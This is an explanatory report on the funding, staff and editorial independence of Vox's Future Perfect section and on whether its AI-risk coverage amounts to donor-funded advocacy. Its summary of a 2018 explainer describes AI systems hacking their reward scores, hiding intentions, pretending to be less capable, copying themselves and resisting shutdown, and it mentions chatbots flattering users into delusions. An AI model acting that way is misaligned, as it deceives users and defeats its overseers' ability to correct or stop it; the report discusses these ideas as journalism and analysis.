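# Vox's Future Perfect and donor-funded journalism about AI risk

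## How Future Perfect was set up and who has paid for it

Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, covers problems its editors think are important and neglected. It launched on 15 October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its subjects have included malaria, extreme poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the danger that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Donors have paid for much of its work, which raises the question of whether such journalism educates the public or is advocacy presented as news.

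Vox made its name with explainer journalism, articles that set out the background of a subject and what is at stake rather than report new events. Future Perfect uses that form to cover the concerns of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists consider AI a high priority because they see it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

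Arguments about the money depend on two more terms. Editorial independence is the rule that funders of journalism do not choose it, see it in advance or change it. Advocacy is work that aims to win support for a cause or policy, rather than to inform readers whatever they conclude. A desk can be editorially independent of its donors and still produce advocacy if its own writers set out to win readers over.

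### The malaria argument and the Rockefeller grant

The idea grew out of an old disagreement between two journalists, Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, who had covered Senate procedure together at the Washington Post before Klein co-founded Vox. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, described the disagreement in *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk at a conference of effective altruists. Piper said Matthews would ask whether the story of the day was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." Piper did not think that was quite true, but described the new section as an attempt to give more coverage to important problems like malaria.

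Matthews gave a similar reason at the launch, in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). He said some topics with large effects on people got little coverage in a newspaper's usual sections. Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins were to write for the section, and Matthews was to lead it with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. They planned a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast. The first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and a piece on epidemics by the official who had run the Obama administration's response to Ebola.

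The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months. Its spokesperson, Matt Herrick, told Nieman Lab that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take bold ideas, that wealthy people and organisations were stepping forward to back them, and that Vox's project would explore the social impact of those efforts. The foundation's stated interest was in poverty and the effects of large-scale giving, and Herrick did not mention AI.

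Most of what is known about how far the foundation steered the coverage comes from Piper, whose job the grant helped to create. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Piper said that Rockefeller "did not give us very much editorial direction" and wanted only to make room for coverage of important issues away from the news cycle. That wording allows for some direction, but the desk's early output does not look like publicity for a foundation. A list of Piper's ten best articles, which 80,000 Hours chose and published with the interview, includes one on the problem with a $2 billion charitable gift from Jeff Bezos. The podcast's second season looked at how donors have shaped the movements they fund, "for good and sometimes for ill", as Piper put it.

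Future Perfect had closer ties to effective altruism than to Rockefeller. Piper described herself, Matthews and Klein as effective altruists who had taken on the project because they thought it could do a lot of good. In the same talk, she insisted that Future Perfect was "not an EA project". Vox had avoided putting the movement's name on the section, partly to keep the journalists free and partly so that readers would not blame the movement for the journalists' mistakes. She compared Future Perfect, which assumed its readers cared about the most important questions in the world, to sports pages, which assume their readers care about sport. The comparison is only partly helpful, because effective altruists and their critics disagree about which questions matter most, while sports editors seldom have to defend their view of what counts as a sport.

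Hiring also brought the movement's outlook into the newsroom. Piper had run Stanford's effective altruism group as a student, and she told Wiblin and Harris that she had joined Vox for effective altruist reasons. No donor had to ask her to favor hiring people from that background. When asked whether other outlets should copy the model, she said she was not sure she would expect an AI desk to do any good if it was set up without such hires.

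### What a grant buys

A site funded by advertising needs many readers, and articles about the day's political fight attract them. Future Perfect had no page-view targets, though Piper said that many departments at Vox did. Vox kept the advertising income from the section's articles, but the section did not depend on it to survive.

Articles on global health and development seldom reached more than the 10,000 or so people who read nearly everything the desk published, while one on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days. Although the desk had no targets, articles tied to the news still drew more readers. When Wiblin and Harris interviewed her in early 2019, Piper's most-read piece argued that billionaires with political goals have better options than running for president. It had come out on the day that Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks, announced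 that he might run. An article explaining the research on job-skills programmes in poor countries would not draw that many readers, but the grant let the desk publish such articles anyway.

Time per story is a weaker part of the case, since the money mostly bought freedom in choosing subjects. Piper said that on an ordinary day she sent her editor about three ideas, got one or two back, phoned researchers, and tried to file before going home, while the two of them finished editing the previous day's article. The aim was a story every working day, and the usual result was four a week. She could ask for another day if a subject proved more complicated than expected, and the desk dropped a fair number of stories. By the time of her talk later that year, the figure was three or four a week, which she called slightly slower than the rest of Vox. That pace offered some relief from the daily rush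 but was still clearly faster than an investigative team's.

Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she looked for subjects in effective altruists' forums, chat servers and Facebook groups, noting things people seemed confused about. She then checked the news, especially about big philanthropists, and new research in development economics and health. Much of her raw material therefore came from the effective altruism movement, but her editor chose among her ideas based on what Vox's general audience would like and what would make a solid story.

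Future Perfect might have kept covering AI without donors. When the moderator of the 2019 talk asked what would have happened without grants, Piper replied that Vox had planned to keep the writers, and that they would probably have shifted towards the topics that drew readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. If she was right, the grants protected articles about poverty more than articles about AI. But her account of what the writers would have covered is a guess, and she gave it years before chatbots made AI a daily news story. It also leaves open which AI articles would have survived, since articles about a striking new program and articles about human extinction may not attract the same readers.

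Piper also measured success by the charitable donations Vox prompted, which few newsrooms would do. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities based on evidence of how much good they do per dollar, asks its donors what led them to give. Donors who named Vox gave roughly $250,000 in 2018. Piper thought the true sum was higher, though Future Perfect could not take all the credit because it had existed for only the last part of that year.

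### The donors after Rockefeller

Rockefeller did not renew its funding. Piper said the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch from its normal work. She also said the desk would probably refuse money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, or from Open Philanthropy, its largest grantmaker. She said such a grant would make readers, "and possibly us", doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought.

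A page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists the major donors up to 2023 but not how much they gave. Two services that compile American tax filings, Granted AI and Grantable (*Bemc Foundation*), report the amounts for the BEMC Foundation, a private foundation in Greenwich, Connecticut.

| Years | Donor | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Rockefeller Foundation | $380,000 over 14 months | Nieman Lab |
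| 2020 | James McClave | not stated | EA Forum |
| 2020–2021 | Animal Charity Evaluators | not stated | EA Forum |
| 2021 | BEMC Foundation | $611,527 | Granted AI |
| 2022 | BEMC Foundation | $1,834,581 | Granted AI |
| 2023 | BEMC Foundation | about $612,000 | Granted AI |
| 2024 | BEMC Foundation | $2,418,054 | Grantable |

The BEMC grants come to about $5.5 million, more than fourteen times what Rockefeller gave. (Granted AI also lists a total of $3.67 million for the years to 2023, which is too high by the amount of one grant, probably because that grant was counted twice.) The foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also made a grant in the same period.

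The donors in the table are less varied than they appear. James McClave, the 2020 donor, is also president of the BEMC Foundation, whose only other officer is Emily Berger. In a CNN report, *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, Tolan identified them as a married couple who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and McClave as an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. So for at least five years, from 2020 to 2024, Future Perfect had money from McClave or from a foundation that he and Berger run. The Rockefeller grant was a small and slightly odd item in a large institution's budget, whereas Future Perfect is one of only two grantees BEMC has ever had.

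BEMC also gave GiveWell $1 million in 2023 and $4 million in 2024, so one couple has been funding both a charity evaluator and a news desk that sends readers to it. The timing is evidence against anything improper. Piper was already recommending GiveWell in 2019, before BEMC's first recorded grant, and said the desk would do so only as long as it thought GiveWell was the best place to send people. She added that if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts, they would cover it in detail. Such coverage would now also be bad news for the desk's main known donor.

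Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates others, is a similar case on a smaller scale. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Piper named its staff among the researchers she had consulted for an article on which kinds of animal campaigns are effective. About a year later, the group was a donor to Future Perfect. The amount it gave is unclear. Siviq's *Vox Media LLC*, another compilation of tax returns, lists a $130,686 payment from the group to Vox Media for "Media" in the 2022 tax year, but the entry does not name Future Perfect, and the year falls just outside the dates on the EA Forum's list.

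The stated purpose in BEMC's filings changed along with the sums. For 2023 it was to fund the programme's operations. For 2024 Grantable reproduces a longer text, according to which the programme "expanded coverage on ai safety, public health, animal welfare", economic development and policymaking. BEMC's filing thus counted AI safety coverage among the things the grant had supported. The past tense reads as an account of what the desk had done with the money, and it does not prove that the donors ordered the coverage.

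### The desk in late 2026

Future Perfect had grown to nine people by August 2022, according to the EA Forum. At least three have since left, including its founder and its best-known writer on AI.

Piper left first. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* reported on 17 August 2025 that The Argument, a new liberal magazine, had hired her as a staff writer, and The Argument's *The Team* lists AI among her subjects. Matthews left next, after 12 years at Vox. Roush (2025), in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, reported on 28 October that he was moving to Open Philanthropy. Three weeks later the grantmaker announced that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and Matthews started there in December. According to Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*, he works in a fund for "abundance and growth", not in AI. Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director,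 was also a member of the Future Perfect team and had covered AI among other subjects. Roush (2026), in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*, reported on 24 August that he too was leaving for Coefficient Giving, as a senior editor and writer, and named no successor.

Two of the three now work for the grantmaker whose money Piper had said the desk would probably turn down. Piper's new employer, The Argument, also has a tie to it. The Nation (2025) named Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main funder, among The Argument's backers. A later job is poor evidence about earlier articles, and journalists who have spent years writing about philanthropy have obvious reasons to work in it. But even if a newsroom refuses a grantmaker's money, its writers, their sources and their future employers still move in the same small circle.

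James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems completed its purchase of Vox, New York Magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network in July 2026 and kept Jim Bankoff as chief executive. Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands* (2026) had put the value of the three at around $300 million. Six weeks after the sale closed, Vox laid off four employees. Katz's *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (2026) cites a source who said the cuts had nothing to do with the change of owner. It also reports that the editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, told staff that coverage would now concentrate on changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. AI could fit under several of those headings, but the list does not mention it.

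It is harder to establish who pays for Future Perfect today, because the newest BEMC filing in Grantable's data, which the service updated in September 2026, covers 2024. That filing shows the foundation still held $33.4 million, enough for McClave and Berger to make several more grants of the same size.

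## How Future Perfect explains AI risk, and whether that is advocacy

Two months after Future Perfect launched, Vox published the section's fullest early account of the danger from AI, Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018). It is an explainer in nine questions, from what AI is to how worried readers should be. Future Perfect's writers have since investigated OpenAI and questioned the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so the charge of advocacy fits some of their articles much better than others.

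### The 2018 explainer

Piper defined narrow AI as a system that beats people at one well-defined task, such as chess, and general AI, which did not exist in 2018, as one that would surpass them at many. She argued that narrow systems were becoming less narrow because programmers were letting them learn instead of writing rules for each task. But a system can learn something other than what its makers wanted. If they reward it for a high score in a video game and it finds a way to hack the scoring, it will do that instead of playing well. Rosie Campbell, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, said such failures were small examples of the larger worry about general AI.

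Piper argued that a computer could one day be as smart as a person. The cost of computing power was falling about tenfold every ten years, and many methods that had seemed useless worked once researchers could run them with more computing power. She also described an AI that is worse than people at everything except building AI. It could build a better AI engineer, which could then build an even better one. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

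Her third question, how AI could wipe people out, carries most of the weight. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system pursues the goal it learned in training, which may differ from the one its makers had in mind.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off.
3. A capable enough system will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goal.
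4. If people are in the way, the system has no reason to spare them.

For the first step, Piper used real cases from a list by Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and scored them on how high their feet rose. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. The two middle steps come from a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. For the last step, Piper used Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to ants on land that engineers are about to flood, and a thought experiment about a system whose goal is to estimate a number with high confidence. The system kills everyone with a biological weapon so that it can use all the world's computers for the calculation.

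The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. The pole-creatures existed, but Omohundro was reasoning about what a goal-seeking machine would do. Piper blurred that difference when she wrote that AI systems already preserve themselves and gather resources, but that "it takes the form of weird glitches in games". In her examples, systems exploit badly chosen scores, and none protects itself from shutdown.

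The remaining questions mostly deal with objections. Piper wrote that turning the machine off might not work, because a clever system could hide its intentions, pretend to be dumber than it was, or send copies of itself elsewhere. Nor would it necessarily work out morality for itself, she replied, since it might understand human values perfectly well and still act on the goals it started with. She was less careful when she wrote that "most experts in the AI field" thought AI was likelier than climate change to kill everyone. She gave no survey figure and relied on the opinion of analysts of existential risk, who are a different group.

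Sceptics appear in the introduction and in at least four of the nine answers, but the article includes little of their reasoning. Piper quoted the headline of an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, "No, experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity", without giving his reasons, and immediately followed it with a reply by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, appears as a sceptic who still wanted people to work on safety. The objections Piper did explain were mostly about timing: that advanced AI was far off, that current methods needed too much data and careful tuning, and that hype could hurt the field. No one in the article disputes the claim that most needed challenging, which is that a highly capable system would behave like Omohundro's goal-seeker.

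Piper told readers that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. She disclosed this in the sixth answer, but had already presented the views of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the fourth.

Eight years later, several of the explainer's statements are out of date. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of it, but chatbots now answer detailed questions about whole books. She called self-driving cars mediocre, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. She estimated that about 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, and the number is far higher today. Her central prediction about the technology, that general methods of learning would replace specialised ones, has held up well. AI systems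 also now write much of the code at the companies that build them, which makes the idea of AI improving AI seem less strange than it did in 2018.

Her warning that developers were building systems they did not understand has also held up. Companies did not intend to make chatbots that flatter users into delusions, but some chatbots did this, and kept doing it after the companies tried to make them less sycophantic. None of this shows whether a much more capable system would kill people to reach its goals.

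### The OpenAI documents

The explainer made an argument about the future, but Piper's best-known reporting on AI was about a contract that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's team on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned within days of each other, and other former employees stayed oddly quiet. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published on 17 May, Piper explained their silence. She had seen an exit agreement that barred departing staff from criticising the company for life, or from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars.

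OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and reported in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (22 May 2024) that Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company wide power to take back equity. OpenAI had given some departing employees seven days to sign. It had also warned one former employee, who had hired a lawyer, that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed, which can be nearly as bad for a shareholder in a private company as losing the shares.

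On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it was also releasing them from their promises not to criticise it, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them, and removing the language from its exit paperwork. Piper had also called on OpenAI to commit to never shutting critics out of share sales, but it had not done so when she published.

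A reader who thinks human extinction by AI is nonsense could still use this reporting. Piper published key documents, quoted an employment lawyer, put questions to the company and updated the articles with its answers. She was also open about her own view, writing in the first article that OpenAI frustrated "those of us who care deeply" about AI going well. Her interest in AI safety probably helped her see why the contracts mattered, and may have helped her find sources, but the story relies on the signatures as evidence.

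### Doubts within Vox

Matthews was once a doubter himself. In a 2015 Vox article, he criticised effective altruists for their growing focus on AI risk. Others have since made a harsher version of that complaint. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, for example, accuses the movement of attracting people with appeals about global poverty and then moving them on to AI doom.

The clearest recent challenge from Future Perfect's own writers is a 2025 essay by Sigal Samuel, who was on the team by 2021. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has put the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told Samuel that his own figure was "above 95 percent". Samuel compared their account with a rival one in which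 AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and society adapts to it with research and regulation.

Samuel found each story persuasive while reading it but could hardly hold both in mind at once. Samuel took this as a sign that the two camps differed in their basic assumptions and values as well as in how they read the evidence, and asked whether a third account might be better than either. Samuel's essay presented the doubters' view of where AI is going as a full account, which Piper had not done in 2018.

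Vox went further in April 2026 with Shayna Korol's *No, AI is not the end of the world*, about Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc*. The headline directly contradicts the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and Vox subtitled the piece "The case for AI realism". Korol thought the film had come too late.

### The charge of advocacy

Critics of donor-funded warnings about AI mostly have a target larger than Vox. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used that research in November 2025 to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Applied to Future Perfect, the argument would go like this:

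1. The desk picks its subjects by a moral theory, effective altruism.
2. Its donors share that theory.
3. Readers take what a news site publishes as neutral.
4. Therefore its work on AI is advocacy presented as news.

Hardly anyone disputes that effective altruism guides the choice of subjects. The organisers of Piper's 2019 talk introduced Future Perfect as covering critical issues "through the lens of effective altruism". The usual defence is Piper's comparison with sports pages, since every newsroom selects subjects by some set of values, even if that is a preference for conflict or celebrity. But a theory of what matters can still bias coverage when every sentence is true, because it determines which dangers get a long explainer. Effective altruism also has organisations that gain from the attention. In 2020 the EA Handbook, the movement's introductory course, included Piper's explainer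 as a reading on AI risk.

McClave and the BEMC Foundation seem to like the outlook of the desk they have funded, but that is weak evidence that they control its writers. Weiss-Blatt's argument is stronger against campaign groups. In Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 per cent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely reported open letter that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A campaign group exists to spread its message, so it would be strange for one to publish Samuel's essay, as Vox did. Still, one essay cannot rule out subtler donor influence on whom the desk hires and what it covers.

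The claim about readers is the hardest to judge. Future Perfect's motto, "Finding the best ways to do good", states its purpose openly, but Vox kept the name "effective altruism" off the section, and Piper did not mention the movement in her 2018 explainer. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that coverage should reflect how far effective altruists and the related rationalist community shape the debate. By that standard the explainer falls short, even with Piper's note about her donations. Some readers discount what they read in Vox. AllSides, a site that sorts news by political leaning, filed the story about the leaked OpenAI documents under "From The Left". But that label would not help them spot a view about human extinction, which divides people on both the left and the right.

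Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a desk could choose its subjects by a theory, take money from people who share it, have trusting readers, and still only inform them. The argument also needs a premise about the purpose of the articles, which varies. Piper did try to persuade readers in the 2018 explainer, which she ended by telling them that "we should definitely be doing our homework", meaning research on safety. It is fair to call that advocacy for a modest goal. It is harder to say that she presented it as news, because the title begins with "The case for", although the question-and-answer format looks more like a reference work. The OpenAI articles contain opinions, but readers can separate them from the documents.

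Accuracy and fairness to opponents are a better test than motive, because outsiders can check them. An effective altruist writing as kbog (2019) tried to check both in *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*, a January 2019 post on the movement's own forum. The post reviewed half a dozen articles, mostly about politics and social policy. It exempted Piper's work, which kbog thought generally valuable, so it is poor evidence about the coverage of AI.

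One example was Matthews's article on whether it would be right to kill Hitler as a baby. kbog objected that Matthews had exaggerated the role of great men in history, and had given up on the moral question because nobody can know how history would otherwise have gone. kbog argued that a sensible person would weigh the likely outcomes anyway. Aidan O'Gara replied that Matthews had not given up on the question. Matthews wrote in the article that saving millions from nuclear terrorism would be worth doing even if the long-term effects were unknown. After learning that the article was republished from 2015, kbog changed "poor" to "flawed" throughout the post. Another commenter, JoshYou, thought that none of the examples were poor journalism, though they would make poor reports on how to do good.

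Much of the complaint was that Future Perfect was not devoted enough to effective altruism. According to kbog, Vox knew how to win support for causes it favoured but was not using that skill for the movement. This weakens the claim that the section is the movement's publicity arm, though some of the replies lend that claim some support. O'Gara wanted to make Future Perfect "more EA, not less" and urged effective altruists to treat Vox's writers as part of their own group. Aaron Gertler noted with approval that Matthews had changed his position on AI risk since his earlier criticism, and hoped other journalists would learn the subject from Piper. A commenter named Jeremy guessed that most readers did not know about the connection, which, if true, would support the charge about trusting readers.

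Fairness is harder to check than accuracy, because the two sides disagree about what it requires. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Weiss-Blatt attacked the film Korol reviewed because it put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, as if their views deserved equal weight. Samuel's matched pair of worldviews is presumably open to the same objection. Someone who finds Yudkowsky convincing would instead want him given more weight than Li. Both sides could accept the lower standard of giving an opponent's actual reasons, which the 2018 explainer did not do for Etzioni.

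### Experiments on readers

Some critics also say that stories about extinction take attention from harms that AI already causes, an objection that does not depend on donors or motives. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously but complains that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public. Sacks blames the industry's opponents for much the same fear, so he and Ball cannot both be right about who is mainly responsible.

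Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit, and then asked about their concerns. People worried more about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

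That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry. It does not address AlgorithmWatch's complaint, which is about public debate and governance, where editors with limited space and legislators with limited time have to choose between topics. Reading headlines is also much less exposure than reading a nine-part explainer, let alone following one section for years. The result does suggest that warnings of catastrophe can change opinions, at least for the length of a survey, so it matters how fairly Future Perfect writes them.

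*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rose more when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than when they dealt with extinction. The paper is openly about how to get people to act, and two of its four authors worked for the Seismic Foundation and another for the campaign agency Blue State. Future Perfect's coverage fits the finding rather badly, and a campaigner who followed the paper's advice would write a very different article from the one Piper wrote seven years earlier.

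No known study measures Future Perfect's effect on what its readers believe about AI. The closest available measure is GiveWell's record of donors who named Vox, which concerns gifts to charity.

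## Donors with a stake in the story: Bankman-Fried and an Anthropic investor

Two of Future Perfect's donors had invested in Anthropic, which the desk covers. Sam Bankman-Fried gave the desk one grant, four months before Bahamian authorities arrested him on American fraud charges. James McClave has attracted far less attention but has funded the desk for much longer. His BEMC Foundation has paid for much of its work since 2021.

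### The Bankman-Fried grant

In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future, a foundation that Bankman-Fried ran with his brother Gabe, awarded Future Perfect $200,000. The grant was for a 2023 reporting project on "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress", as quoted in Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*. By that description, it was not for articles about AI risk.

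Future Perfect disclosed the grant that same month in a Vox article by Matthews about how rich effective altruism had become. Where the article discussed Bankman-Fried, then worth about $12.8 billion, Matthews added a note that Future Perfect had received a project grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation.

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November after passing billions of dollars of its customers' money to his hedge fund, Alameda Research. Vox put the reporting project on hold. A month later, in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Matthews disclosed the grant again. He wrote that Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence under the grant, as it did under all its grants. This account comes from Future Perfect, which received the money, though such terms are common.

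Matthews also said the desk was still discussing what to do with the grant. He wrote that it was "more complicated than just giving it back" because the money might not reach the victims. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quoted this with some scorn. Defector had asked Vox how much of the grant it had spent and on what, and at first got no answer. On 19 December a spokesperson replied that Vox had spent $14,000 before the news of the bankruptcy, and that Future Perfect intended to give the remaining $186,000 to a restitution fund "if and when" one was created.

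It is unclear whether Vox ever paid the money it had promised. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, announced on 20 December 2022 that it would return the $1.6 million it had received from the same Bankman-Fried foundation (ProPublica 2022). In November 2023 it agreed to give the money to the group of bankrupt companies, led by FTX and Alameda, that was to repay customers. So within a year, a newsroom could return its grant without waiting for a special fund. Vox Media's sale of Vox to Lupa Systems makes it harder to say who would now be responsible for Vox's promise.

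Vox's grant was small compared with the foundation's others to journalism.

| Recipient | Promised | Received | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | $200,000 | $200,000 | Obstacles to innovation |
| ProPublica | $5 million | $1.6 million | Pandemics and biosecurity |
| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | Pandemic prevention and biosafety |
| Law and Justice Journalism Project | not stated | about $630,000 | Criminal justice |

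The ProPublica figures come from ProPublica itself, and Defector gives higher ones. The Law and Justice Journalism Project had no other funder in its first year and had to look for new ones after the collapse. Future Perfect was in much less danger, because the BEMC Foundation gave it about nine times as much as Bankman-Fried did in 2022.

### The messages to Piper

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, Piper wrote to Bankman-Fried on Twitter. In *SBF replied to my private message*, Piper (2022) explained that she had talked to him over Zoom that summer for a profile and did not expect him to answer. He answered at length, and Vox published the exchange on 16 November. When Piper asked whether his talk of ethics was "mostly a front", he said yes, adding that this was not all of it "but it's a lot". In public he was still saying that he wanted to raise money and "make customers whole", according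 to CryptoGlobe's *Confessions of a former crypto genius and reactions of the crypto community* (2022). In *The founder of FTX is unraveling before our eyes*, Roberts (2022) argued that Bankman-Fried's admissions, including the messages to Piper, could only speed his way to prison.

Bankman-Fried then complained on Twitter that he had been talking to a friend and had not meant the messages to be public. By the usual convention of American journalism, a conversation with a known reporter is on the record, even between friends, unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. He knew Piper was a reporter because she had interviewed him for a profile.

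His complaint has slightly more force if it is about trust. Piper belonged to the movement he had helped to pay for, and he may have taken her for a sympathetic listener. Members of that movement, commenting on the EA Forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, argued over how friendly the exchange had been. But people often tell reporters too much because they trust them, and the public had a strong interest in what Bankman-Fried thought he had done with billions of dollars of other people's money. The post also gave a better reason to be careful with the messages, which was that Bankman-Fried had lied in earlier interviews to protect his image and much of what he told Piper looked like more of the same.

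Soave (2022), in *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, suspected that Bankman-Fried had hoped to buy loyalty, and complained that the New York Times and the Washington Post were treating his downfall gently. Soave acknowledged that neither paper had taken Bankman-Fried's money. His best evidence of Bankman-Fried's cynicism came from Vox, which had taken it. If anything, these examples count against the idea that grants explain soft coverage.

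Still, publishing the messages was an easy test of independence. By mid-November Bankman-Fried had no more grants to give, and embarrassing him may even have helped the desk distance itself from him. Investigating him in August, when he was rich and widely admired, would have been much harder. Matthews's article that month told readers about the grant but did not uncover the fraud, which hardly any journalist had done. Our World in Data, an organisation in the same circle that publishes research on global problems, was more careful with the money. It turned down an offer from another of Bankman-Fried's funds after its trustees made their own checks, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

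### The case against patronage

Defector did not believe the claim that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty, and called the people making it disingenuous. It objected to an economy in which newsrooms see begging from the very rich as their best hope of survival. It argued that the more newsrooms rely on such people, the more likely it is that some of the money will turn out to be stolen. It wanted public funding, democratic control of newsrooms, and openness about money at every stage of producing the news.

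The best reply is that every way of paying for news favours some subjects over others. Advertising favours stories that attract many readers. Subscribers pay for coverage of what they already care about, and people in extreme poverty do not subscribe to Vox. Public funding would help, but newsrooms would then depend on governments they have to report on. Defector itself conceded that it was hard to blame a newsroom for taking money where it could.

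A newsroom that accepts this reply can still protect itself by having many donors and depending on none of them. By that standard, the Bankman-Fried grant was a modest risk, since Future Perfect lost one project and carried on, but the BEMC grants are harder to defend.

### An early stake in Anthropic

In a March 2024 CNN story that was mostly about politics, Tolan reported that McClave and his wife ran a second, similarly named nonprofit that had given $7.2 million in 2022 to the main outside group supporting President Biden. Tolan also reported that McClave had taken part in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. The couple declined to comment.

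The EA Forum's page on Anthropic describes the company's first two funding rounds. The first raised $124 million, and its investors included Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving. Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million, and McClave invested in that round too. In 2022, Future Perfect therefore took grants from the foundations of two men who had invested in Anthropic, Bankman-Fried and McClave.

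The size of McClave's stake is not public, and he may have sold some of it, but any part he kept is now worth far more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Jane Street, where McClave worked when CNN wrote about him, also has a stake. It was one of the firms that bought FTX's Anthropic shares out of the bankruptcy in 2024 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*).

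An Anthropic investor could gain or lose from coverage of AI's dangers. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes those dangers seriously, so articles about them could make it look responsible, especially if they make its rivals look reckless. Piper's stories about OpenAI's exit agreements embarrassed Anthropic's main rival. But frightening articles also build support for regulation, which may cost AI companies money.

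Future Perfect has criticised Anthropic on that point. In 2024 Vox's *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* said Anthropic "was supposed to be the good guy" but could not be unless government changed the industry's incentives. It noted that the company was resisting a California bill to regulate AI, had taken money from Google and Amazon, and faced accusations of scraping data from websites without permission. The BEMC Foundation's largest recorded grant to the desk was for the same year, so McClave's funding did not reliably lead to flattering articles about Anthropic.

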